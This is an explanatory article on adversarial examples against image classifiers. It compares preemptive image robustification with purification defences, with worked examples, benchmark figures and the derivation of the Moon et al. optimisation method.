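# Defending images before and after an adversarial attack: preemptive protection and purification compared

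## Adversarial images and the two times to defend against them

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat", "lorry" or "stop sign". Researchers have known since about 2013 that a small, deliberate change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, alters the classifier. Two other kinds of defence change the picture instead and can leave the classifier as it is. Preemptive robustification does this before an attacker can reach the picture, so that later tampering fails. Purification does it just before classification, to remove whatever an attacker may have added.

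### How an attack finds its perturbation

A digital colour image is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with three for each pixel: red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Pictures from the larger ImageNet collection usually reach the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A neural network turns these numbers into one score per class (a "logit"), converts the scores into probabilities, and outputs the most probable class.

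A loss function measures how wrong a network's output is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of the network's internal weights and each pixel value in the image. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the slopes for the pixel values to change the image so that the loss rises.

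The attacker has to stay close to the original, or the exercise is trivial: anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the cat with a lorry. Write c(x) for the class that the classifier gives to an image x, and suppose it is correct. An adversarial example is then an image x′ such that

c(x′) ≠ c(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the attack budget, and the bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a pixel value of 120 out of 255 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. That is about 3 per cent of the full range, but all 3,072 values may change by that much at once. For ImageNet the common budget is 4/255. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum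 of the squared changes, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of that to shift one value by half its range, or to shift every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, so results measured under the two budgets are not directly comparable.

The simplest way to spend an L-infinity budget is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes a single step:

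x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and y is the correct class. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, so a pixel's value goes up by the whole budget if its slope is positive and down by the same amount if it is negative. Our pixel at 120 becomes either 128 or 112.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny changes matter with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average weight has magnitude m, changing every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change per pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but they appear to be close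 enough for the argument to apply. On a collection of handwritten digits, one step with ε = 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images.

One step relies on the slopes at the starting image, and those slopes change as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

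xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π returns any image outside the budget to the nearest image inside it. Under the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each value. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, four upward steps take a value from 120 to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better.

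An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target network can use another network, called a surrogate, to create an adversarial image and then try that image on the target. These transfer attacks often work because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, but the attacks are usually weaker than those computed on the target itself.

### Three accuracies, and the trouble with weak attacks

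Suppose a test uses 100 images. The classifier labels 90 of them correctly when nobody has touched them, so its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. The testers then attack every image within a stated budget, and the classifier still labels 60 correctly; its robust accuracy under that attack is 60 per cent. For 40 images there is also a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can lead to a wrong label. Its certified accuracy is 40 per cent. (Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority, is the best-known way to get such proofs for large networks.)

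For the 20 images between 40 and 60, nobody has found an adversarial example or proved that none exists. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere in that gap, so the tested figure is only an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. The gap can be very small. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists one small network with 44.73 per cent clean accuracy, 32.64 per cent robust accuracy and 32.24 per cent provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Almost all the images that survived attack are provably robust, but the network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images.

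A network's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. One network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened scored 87.3 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images, 56.1 per cent under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. When they computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and transferred it, the hardened network's accuracy was 64.2 per cent. When they computed it on a version trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0 per cent, so close to the clean score that this test alone would have made the network seem almost fully robust.

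Some defences hinder the attack without making the classifier more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, which other attacks could get around. A network can also have useless gradients by accident. If it assigns the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

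Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. It combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image so far.
- The same procedure with a different loss, a ratio of differences between class scores. Rescaling the scores leaves this ratio unchanged, so the rounding problem largely disappears.
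- A search for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it survives all four of its attacks. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published classifiers without random components, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. One network kept 89.48 per cent accuracy under the first of the four attacks and 0.00 per cent under the second, so a paper that reported only the first result would have made the network look highly robust.

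*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, though, and it can overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse classifier at 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10 per cent under an attack adapted to its added component. Another entry's accuracy falls from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent under only two of AutoAttack's four attacks when Square Attack gets 30 restarts. This weakness of a fixed test matters a good deal for defences that alter the image, because they also add components.

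### Adversarial training, the usual foundation

The hardened network in the example above came from adversarial training. The idea is to attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers to the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers: find the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(θ, x + η, y), taken over all changes η within the budget.

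The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that PGD produces. Each training update therefore includes a whole attack, so the method takes a lot of computation. A good result against PGD also doesn't prove that the model can resist every other attack.

In April 2026, an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 ranked first on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68 per cent clean accuracy and 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network on the same list has 94.78 per cent clean accuracy and 0.0 per cent robust accuracy. These figures are useful for judging the gains reported for defences that operate on images.

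The nearly equal clean accuracies are a little misleading because the defended network is much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the defended classifiers on the leaderboard with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended classifiers were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images, or 7.92 points less accurate when Bunzel kept only exact matches of design. Working on the image is appealing partly because it might avoid some of this loss of accuracy.

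### One photograph, from camera to classifier

Suppose someone photographs a friend and posts the picture on a social network, where a classifier tags it automatically. The company trained that classifier, perhaps adversarially, long before the photo was taken, so any training-time defences were already in place.

Preemptive robustification happens while the owner still has the only copy of a picture. In *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022), the owner's software makes a small change to the image within a defence budget δ, keeps the robustified image, and discards the original. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) places this step on the phone or desktop, alongside the filters and watermarks that people already apply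 before they upload. It excludes attackers who have tampered with the camera or the editing software, because they get to the picture before it is robustified.

After the owner uploads the picture, a man-in-the-middle attacker can intercept it on its way to the service and add a perturbation within the attack budget ε. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) treats storage and transmission as a separate stage between training and classification, which earlier defences had mostly overlooked. The service receives the picture without knowing whether anyone has altered it. Purification happens at this point, usually with a generative model that moves the picture closer to natural images before the classifier labels it.

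Image owners can apply preemptive protection without needing the service's cooperation, but it covers only the images they choose to protect. The service runs purification on every image it receives, which takes computing time and sometimes lowers accuracy, including on images that nobody attacked.

Preemptive protection and purification can each be combined with adversarial training, and researchers often do this. Wang and colleagues tested both on the WideResNet-94-16 design at 8/255. The classifier alone kept 74.0 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a purifier raised this to 79.4 per cent, and their preemptive method raised it to 86.3 per cent. Harder tests are needed before concluding that acting early is better, because the white-box attackers in their threat model knew the classifier but not the defence, and defences have a history of being tested against weak attacks. Wang and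 colleagues also regard preemption as unsuitable for classifiers without some robustness of their own, whereas a purifier can protect an ordinary classifier.

These practical differences stem from what each defender has to work with. The owner has the original picture but must prepare for an attack that has not happened yet, while the service receives the picture after any attack and must guess what the original looked like. What does a defender gain or lose by acting before the attack instead of after it?

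## Who moves first, and what each defence assumes about the attacker

Each defence can be modelled as a game with a fixed order of moves. In both games, the attacker wants a wrong label and can change the image only within the attack budget ε. The games differ in who changes the image first and in what the attacker has to fool.

### The two games

Take an image x whose correct class is y. In preemption, the owner moves first and picks a robustified image xᵣ within δ of x. The attacker receives xᵣ and picks an image x′ within ε of it. The service then outputs c(x′), using the same classifier c as before. The owner can win if

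some xᵣ with ‖xᵣ − x‖ ≤ δ has c(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵣ‖ ≤ ε.

Moon and colleagues define the robust region of a classifier as the set of images whose label stays the same under every change within ε. The owner looks for an image in this region that has the correct label and is within δ of the original. Increasing δ can only add candidates, and when δ is zero, the only candidate is the original, so the condition becomes ordinary robustness.

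Adversarial training searches for one set of weights that will withstand attacks on every image, whereas preemption keeps the weights fixed and searches for a separate change to each image. Liang and Pun consider this one advantage of preemption, because no single model has to be robust on every kind of input.

In purification, the attacker handles the image first and picks x′ within ε of x. The service runs x′ through a purifier g and outputs c(g(x′)). The service wins if

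c(g(x′)) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Many purifiers add random noise, so g gives a slightly different result on each run and the condition may hold only with some probability.

Preemption therefore changes the image from which the attack starts, while purification changes the function under attack. Preemption does little for an ordinary classifier because moving the image helps only if it can reach a region where the classifier is robust, and an ordinary classifier may have almost no such region. Wang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network with 94.8 per cent clean accuracy and 0.0 per cent accuracy under PGD. Even protective changes computed on that same network raised accuracy under attack to only 0.6 per cent. A purifier can do better here because the combined function c(g(x)) may have a large robust region even if c alone has almost none.

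### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a linear classifier computes the score

s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.95.

For all three images below, a positive score means the classifier gives the correct label. Both budgets are 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, and the example omits the usual limits on pixel values.

The most damaging attack lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which loses 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7 points. The owner can make the opposite change in advance and gain 0.7 points. The purifier relies on all the natural images in this example having two equal pixels. It replaces both pixels with their average, which gives the nearest point on the line x₁ = x₂.

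| Score after each step | A (0.5, 0.5) | B (0.9, 0.9) | C (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Attacked, no defence | −0.25 | −0.65 | −0.75 |
| Robustified | 1.15 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Robustified, then attacked | 0.45 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Ordinary attack, then purified | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Attack designed for the purifier, then purified | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Without a defence, the attack flips the labels of A and B. With preemption, both keep their labels, because the attacker can at most undo the owner's change. The robustified version of B is (1.0, 0.8), and the best attack on it only returns it to (0.9, 0.9). If the attacker's budget ε differs from the owner's budget δ, an image keeps its label when its original score is above 7(ε − δ). With δ = 0.05 and ε still at 0.1, that threshold is 0.35, so A keeps its label and B does not.

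The owner's push works because it comes before the attack, when the classifier's label for the untouched image is usually right. If the service pushed each image towards its current label after the attack, the attacked version of A would move from −0.25 to −0.95, making the attacker's label more secure.

The purifier completely removes the ordinary attack because that attack moves the two pixels by the same amount in opposite directions, leaving their average unchanged. An attacker who knows about the purifier will instead raise both pixels by 0.1. The result is still on the line, so the purifier does not change it. After purification the score is 0.95 minus the average pixel value, so this attack lowers the score by 0.1, enough to flip B. The attacked version of B is (1, 1), which is image C, a natural image that the classifier gets wrong.

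Even so, the purifier has cut the worst possible damage from 0.7 to 0.1, and A survives the informed attack. A purifier can therefore be useful even if an informed attacker defeats it on some images. It can also undo preemptive protection. Given the robustified B at (1.0, 0.8), this purifier returns (0.9, 0.9), discarding the owner's change.

### Locking in a wrong label

Image C shows a weakness of preemption. The classifier mislabels it before anyone has changed it. An owner who knew the correct label would push C up to 0.65, and the service would then label it correctly as long as nobody attacked it. An owner who trusts the classifier would push C down to −0.75, where no change within 0.1 can raise the score above −0.05, so the wrong label is now robust.

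Owners seldom label their photographs by hand, so Moon and colleagues replace the true label y with the classifier's own prediction c(x) when they robustify an image. As one would expect from this choice, robustification did not change accuracy in their L-infinity results. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 86.72 per cent of the images correctly both before and after. On ImageNet the figure was 56.24 per cent both times, so for nearly 44 of every 100 images the procedure used the defence budget to reinforce a wrong label.

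A better source of labels reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues use one network, chosen for its clean accuracy, to predict the label and another to compute the protective change. Their method raised the clean accuracy of a separate target classifier from 93.9 to 95.9 per cent by correcting some of the target's own mistakes. But if the labelling network is wrong about an image that the target would have classified correctly, the protective change pushes the image towards the wrong class and amounts to an attack. The rise in overall accuracy suggests that the method corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

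In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Frosio and Kautz (2023) train a second neural network, the robustifier, on images with known labels. At run time, the robustifier receives only the image and outputs the protective change directly, with no explicit step that treats the classifier's prediction as the correct label. The change can still move the image toward the wrong class.

The same mechanism makes preemption harmful if an attacker gets to the image first. Suppose malware on a phone has already turned A into (0.4, 0.6), with a score of −0.25. The owner's software treats the wrong label as correct and pushes the score down to −0.95. Preemption therefore needs a clean image to start from, unlike purification, which acts later.

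### What the attacker knows

A grey-box attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier but does not know that the owner has changed the image. This attacker treats xᵣ as an ordinary photograph and looks for an adversarial example near it. A white-box attacker knows the classifier and also the defence, including its settings. A transfer attacker has only a surrogate to work with. (Some attackers can also send images to the service and learn from its answers.)

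Papers use these terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues use "white-box" for the attacker that Moon and colleagues call grey-box, so the 86.3 per cent robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' method is a grey-box result. Wang and colleagues call an attacker who does know about the defence "adaptive", and distinguish three grades by how much the attacker knows about the surrogate on which the owner computed the protection.

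The usual standard for purification is stricter. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker knows the purification procedure and the parameters of the classifier and any additional model. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker lacks only the state of the random number generator. Robust accuracy under this assumption measures something different from robust accuracy against a grey-box attacker, even if both tests use the same ε on the same images.

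Knowing the defence also helps the attacker more against a purifier than against preemption, where it may be useless. An attacker who knows the purifier can compute how c(g(x)) responds to each pixel, instead of how c does. In the two-pixel example, the attack that used this knowledge flipped B, and the one that didn't had no effect. With preemption, if xᵣ is in the robust region, no change within ε of it will alter the label, however much the attacker knows about how the owner found it.

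An attacker can get round this in two ways. If the owner's algorithm only made adversarial examples near xᵣ harder to find, without removing all of them, a better search will succeed. The attacker may also try to work out where the original was and attack from there. Moon and colleagues' white-box attacker takes this second approach, and the attack counts only if the result lies within ε of the original, which the attacker has never seen.

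The two defences involve different secrets. In purification, the secret is the random draws, which are fresh for every image. An owner using preemption has the original image and perhaps the surrogate as secrets. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the surrogate private, like a secret key, and warn that a public robust model, though convenient for the owner, is also available to the attacker.

Owners also lack information, since a service has no reason to tell them which classifier it runs. Moon and colleagues assume that the owner has the classifier. Liang and Pun regard this as unrealistic in most deployments, because whoever prepares an image for storage or transmission usually doesn't know which models will process it, or even for what task. They therefore defend only against transfer attackers, who don't know the classifier either. A service that purifies its inputs doesn't have this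 problem, because it runs the classifier itself.

### Counting the budgets

Preemption involves two changes to the same image, and they can add up. By the triangle inequality,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − xᵣ‖ + ‖xᵣ − x‖ ≤ ε + δ.

If the owner and the attacker each have a budget of 8/255, the owner can raise a pixel from 120 to 128 when robustifying the image, and the attacker can then raise it to 136, which is 16 levels above the original. Wang and colleagues measure the attack from the defended image, and argue that the larger possible distance from the original makes their test harder for the defence.

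That argument is weaker than it looks, because the set of images the attacker can reach is the same size as before and is now centred on an image the owner chose. A grey-box attacker who starts from the robustified B at (1.0, 0.8) cannot reach (0.8, 1.0), the image that an attack on the original would have produced, because it is 0.2 away, which is more than the attacker's budget allows.

A harder test would let the attacker move up to δ + ε from xᵣ. Every image within ε of the original would then be in reach, so any image that was vulnerable before robustification would still be vulnerable after it. In the two-pixel example, the robustified A would fall by 1.4 points, from 1.15 to −0.25, the same value it reaches when attacked without protection. The benefit of preemption depends entirely on limiting how far the attacker can move from the protected copy, or on the attacker not knowing the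 original.

Whether this limit is reasonable depends on why the attacker has to keep changes small. If the reason is that someone might notice larger ones, it is natural to compare the attacked image with the copy that people have, which is xᵣ once the owner has discarded the original. However, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on small perturbations have mostly studied games with no specific security problem behind them, and that real attackers are often free to make obvious changes. Someone who wants to vandalise a holiday photograph, for example, may not mind if the damage is visible. This objection applies to both defences, because both define success in terms of ε.

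The owner also has to choose δ without knowing ε. Wang and colleagues kept their defence budget at 8/255 and varied the budget of a PGD attack that was not adapted to the defence. Robustification raised accuracy from 87.9 to 92.8 per cent at an attack budget of 4/255, from 77.1 to 88.1 per cent at 8/255, and from 38.0 to 60.3 per cent at 16/255. The protection still helped when the attacker could change each pixel by twice as much as the owner could, although accuracy was much lower.

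Researchers choose very different values of δ. Moon and colleagues set it equal to ε in all their experiments because they consider this the natural assumption. Frosio and Kautz go as high as 32/255 on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 8/255, so an attacked image may differ from the original by up to 40/255. They point out that nobody needs to look at the camera's output in a car or a robot, so its appearance matters less. A preemptive method's robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both δ and ε.

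Two methods with the same δ can also change an image by different amounts. When Frosio and Kautz optimised each CIFAR-10 image separately with a budget of 8/255, pixel values typically changed by about 2.6 levels, judging by the average image quality they measured. Their robustifier network changed most values by nearly the full 8 levels.

Purification has no equivalent of δ. The purifier can alter the image almost without limit, since only the classifier receives the result. The constraint is that too much alteration could stop the classifier from recognising the subject.

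### Which cases each defence covers

Preemption requires nothing from the service, but the owner must have the image before any attacker has touched it, and the protective step must run where the attacker cannot interfere. The attacker must also not obtain the original, which is why Moon and colleagues have the owner discard it.

To use purification, a defender must control the inference pipeline, the sequence of steps between receiving an image and outputting a label, but does not need the original image or a particular kind of classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, stress that the generative model in a purifier can be trained without reference to the classifier or to any type of attack, so a service can put the purifier in front of its existing classifier. The main drawback is the added computation for every image. Croce and colleagues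 timed seven purifying defences, which took between 4 and 518 times as long as the underlying classifier alone.

**Intercepted uploads.** Both defences apply when someone alters a photograph between the owner's phone and the service. A digital signature, which lets the recipient detect any change to a file, helps when both ends use it and the file should arrive unaltered. But many sites resize or compress pictures, which also breaks the signature, and detecting a change does not recover the right label. Frosio and Kautz also discuss combining encryption with a neural network, which in their assessment gives only partial protection, needs a secret key and may noticeably alter the image.

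A car's camera may send its images to a server elsewhere. For this setting, the appendix of *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* places the robustifier on the camera. The attacker may know both the robustifier and the classifier in full, but cannot modify the image before transmission or tamper with the robustifier's internal state. The same organisation often owns the camera and the server, so it can train the robustifier and the classifier together, purify images at the server, or do both. An individual uploading a photograph does not have these options.

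**Images that the attacker supplies.** Preemption cannot help when the attacker photographs or creates the image, because no defender had a clean copy to protect. For example, someone trying to get a forbidden image past a content filter will not robustify it first. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must preserve a given starting image, or at least its content, from those who can submit any image, sometimes with the requirement that it look real or have the right content. Preemption addresses only attackers who start from someone else's image. A purifier processes every input, but it may have little to remove if the image is not a slightly altered version of a natural one.

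Piracy falls between these cases. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade a system that recognises copyrighted video. The broadcaster has the footage first and could in principle robustify it before the broadcast. But pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes the video far more than any ε discussed here allows.

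The designer of a physical object, such as a road sign or a typeface, can build the protection into it. This adds a step between defence and attack, because a camera photographs the object under conditions that nobody fully controls before the attacker alters the image. The defence assumes that the attacker may watch the design process but not interfere with it, which is a mild assumption for something made in a factory. Frosio and Kautz tried this with a set of 62 printed characters. They allowed parts of a character to change from black to white, and simulated the camera with random rotation, changes of perspective, noise and blur. The designer knows the correct label of every object, so the protection cannot lock in a classifier's mistake. They did not test attacks on the object itself, such as a sticker on a sign.

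If the attacker tampers with the image before the protective step, preemption fails, as in the malware example. Purification can still work if the change is small, since the service receives the image after the tampering.

### What moving first gains and costs

Frosio and Kautz argue that whoever acts first has a significant advantage. Gilmer and colleagues appear to say the opposite, that the defender is much better off if the attacker acts first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train against them.

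Frosio and Kautz's claim is about the order in which the two sides alter the image, while Gilmer and colleagues' is about the order in which they choose their methods. A defender who alters the image first has the clean version and can choose the attack's starting point. A service with a purifier alters the image last, but it chose the purifier long before the image arrived, so an attacker who knows the purifier can still design an attack around it. Under the white-box assumption, the attacker chooses a method last whether the defence is preemptive protection or purification.

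A service can replace its purifier, and every image it receives afterwards will benefit, but an owner cannot recall a published picture. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in a related field. They tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter people's photographs so that facial recognition models trained on them will fail to identify those people later. Frosio and Kautz cite both tools as examples of the first mover's advantage.

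Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the advantage did not last, because users alter their pictures once and the alterations then have to work against every future model. A company that has collected the pictures can wait for better computer vision. If it has access to the tool that makes the alterations, it can also train a model that resists them, or learn to detect altered pictures.

Fawkes and LowKey work against the company that trains the model, whereas a robustified image is meant to help the service label it correctly. But a robustified image also stays in circulation while attacks improve, and the service may switch to a classifier that the owner's software did not account for. An owner who has discarded the original can't start again from a clean copy, and protecting the image a second time could move it up to another δ from the original.

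## Optimising an image against a known classifier

An image's owner who has a copy of the classifier can compute the same gradients as an attacker and follow them in the opposite direction to lower the loss. Researchers first tried this on physical objects, to help classifiers recognise them in bad viewing conditions.

### Unadversarial examples

The people who build a vision system often control some of the objects it has to recognise. A drone operator, for instance, can repaint the landing pad. Networks and people tend to rely on different visual features, so a colour that stands out to people, such as bright yellow, may not be the best choice for the network. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) therefore use the network's gradients to compute a pattern that minimises the loss an attacker would try to maximise.

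If the designer could set every pixel of every image, the exercise would be pointless, since the designer could simply write the label into the picture. In practice the designer controls one object in the scene, and the pattern has to work from many angles and against many backgrounds. To make a patch for the class "tiger", the procedure is:

1. Start with a square of random pixels.
2. Paste it onto training photographs of tigers at a random position, size and angle.
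3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat with new photographs until the loss stops falling.

The classifier's weights stay fixed. For a three-dimensional object, a graphics program wraps the pattern around a model of the object and places the model in front of a random background. The rest of the procedure is the same.

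The main test used ImageNet photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption. Salman and colleagues added the patches before corrupting the images, and neither the patches nor the classifier had been trained on these corruptions. A patch covering 5 per cent of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the designer chooses each patch from the known label, so the patch works rather like a label that only the network can read. Textures computed in the same way also helped in simulated snow and fog.

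Unlike snow, an attacker looks for the classifier's weakest point. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* points out that unadversarial examples were never meant to withstand attacks. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in the revised version of their paper, first released as *Fast Preemption*. They computed protective changes to CIFAR-10 images on one adversarially trained network, then tested the images on another under a PGD attack of 8/255. Accuracy was 60.2 per cent without protection and 61.7 per cent with unadversarial changes. It was 72.2 per cent with the method of Moon and colleagues, which prepares each image for the worst attack within the budget.

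### Turning a yes-or-no condition into a loss

Moon and colleagues start from the robust region, which in symbols is

R(c) = {x : c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The owner needs a robustified image in this region that also has the correct label y. One way to express this is to count failures:

minimise [c(xᵣ) ≠ y] + [xᵣ ∉ R(c)], subject to ‖xᵣ − x‖ ≤ δ.

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so a total of zero means success. Because the owner seldom knows y, Moon and colleagues use the classifier's prediction c(x) instead. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the count, so a gradient search can't use it to find which way to change the image.

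They therefore replace the brackets with the cross-entropy loss, written ℓ:

h(xᵣ) = ℓ(xᵣ, c(x)) + max ℓ(x′, c(xᵣ)), with the maximum over all x′ within ε of xᵣ.

The first term is small if the network confidently gives the robustified image the same label as the original. The second is small if the network stays confident in the robustified image's label even under the worst attack. But the second term depends on c(xᵣ), which can switch from one class to another while the search is moving xᵣ. Moon and colleagues avoid this by minimising a simpler quantity that refers to a single fixed label:

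h̃(xᵣ) = max ℓ(x′, c(x)), again over all x′ within ε of xᵣ.

Their Lemma 1 justifies minimising h̃ instead of h. If h̃(xᵣ) is at most −log 0.5, or about 0.693, then h(xᵣ) is at most 2h̃(xᵣ). Once h̃ is below that threshold, pushing it towards zero also pushes h towards zero.

The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so the loss at xᵣ is at most h̃. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to a probability of one half, so if h̃ is below 0.693, the network gives the class c(x) more than half of the total probability at xᵣ. The robustified image therefore has the same label as the original. Because the labels are equal, the second term of h equals h̃ and the first is at most h̃, so their sum is at most 2h̃.

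If the true value of h̃ is below 0.693, the classifier gives the original label a probability above one half on every image the attacker can reach. No attack within the budget can then succeed, so xᵣ is in the robust region. An exact maximum below 0.693 would therefore prove robustness, but nobody can compute the exact maximum efficiently for a large network, so Moon and colleagues estimate it by running an attack.

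### An attack inside a search

The resulting method is a bi-level optimisation, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another. The inner problem is the attacker's and the outer one is the owner's. For one photograph, the steps are:

1. Record the classifier's label for the original. This label stays fixed.
2. Set xᵣ to the original image, or to a random point within δ of it.
3. Attack xᵣ. Start from a random point within ε and take 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of ε long, to raise the loss for the fixed label. Call the result x′.
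4. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′, and move xᵣ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss there.
5. If xᵣ is now further than δ from the original, return it to the nearest point within the budget.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 100 rounds in all.

A single attack finds one weak spot near the image, and moving away from it may bring the image closer to another. The general version of the algorithm therefore runs N attacks from different random starts and averages their gradients:

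xᵣ ← Π(xᵣ − β · (1/N) · Σ ∇ℓ(x′ₙ, c(x)))

Here β sets the step size and Π is the projection in step 5. In all their experiments, Moon and colleagues used N = 1 and relied on the fresh random start in each of the 100 rounds. Under the L-infinity norm, they replaced the projection by rewriting each pixel's change using the hyperbolic tangent, a function whose output here always stays within the budget. This let them use a standard optimiser without clipping its results.

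This method differs from an unadversarial change because it includes an inner attack. Minimising the loss only at the image itself can produce an image that the network classifies very confidently but that a small change can push to another label. Minimising the worst loss nearby favours an image whose label survives small changes, even if the network is slightly less confident about the image itself. The two approaches give the same answer for a linear classifier, such as the one in the two-pixel example, because the score has the same slope everywhere, but their answers can differ for a neural network, where the slope varies.

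### Why the second derivatives are left out

Step 4 uses an approximate gradient. Moving xᵣ also changes the attack's path, because PGD starts near xᵣ and follows the slope of the loss at each step. The exact gradient would include the effect of moving xᵣ on each of the 20 attack steps. Each step depends on the slope, so calculating this effect requires second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of memory to compute. Moon and colleagues omit them, in effect treating the displacement from xᵣ to x′ as fixed and shifting both images together.

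Under the L-infinity norm, the shortcut of dropping the second-derivative terms loses nothing, because those terms are already zero. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, and a slight change in a slope almost never changes its sign.

Under the L2 norm, each PGD step follows the gradient divided by its length, and the second derivatives remain. Moon and colleagues prove that each of the 20 steps can then multiply the size of the owner's update by at most

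1 + ασ/‖g‖,

where α is the attack's step size, g is the gradient of the loss, and σ measures how sharply the loss curves. (Formally, σ is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of second derivatives.) As the protection improves, the loss around the image flattens and ‖g‖ approaches zero, so this bound can become enormous. Take α = 0.125, the step size for an L2 budget of 0.5, and suppose σ = 1. The factor is at most 1.125 when the gradient has length 1, but up to 13.5 when it has length 0.01.

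An upper bound shows only that the updates could explode, and σ may shrink along with the gradient, so Moon and colleagues also ran both versions on a CIFAR-10 image. The shortcut robustified the image, but with the exact gradient the updates were unstable and the search failed.

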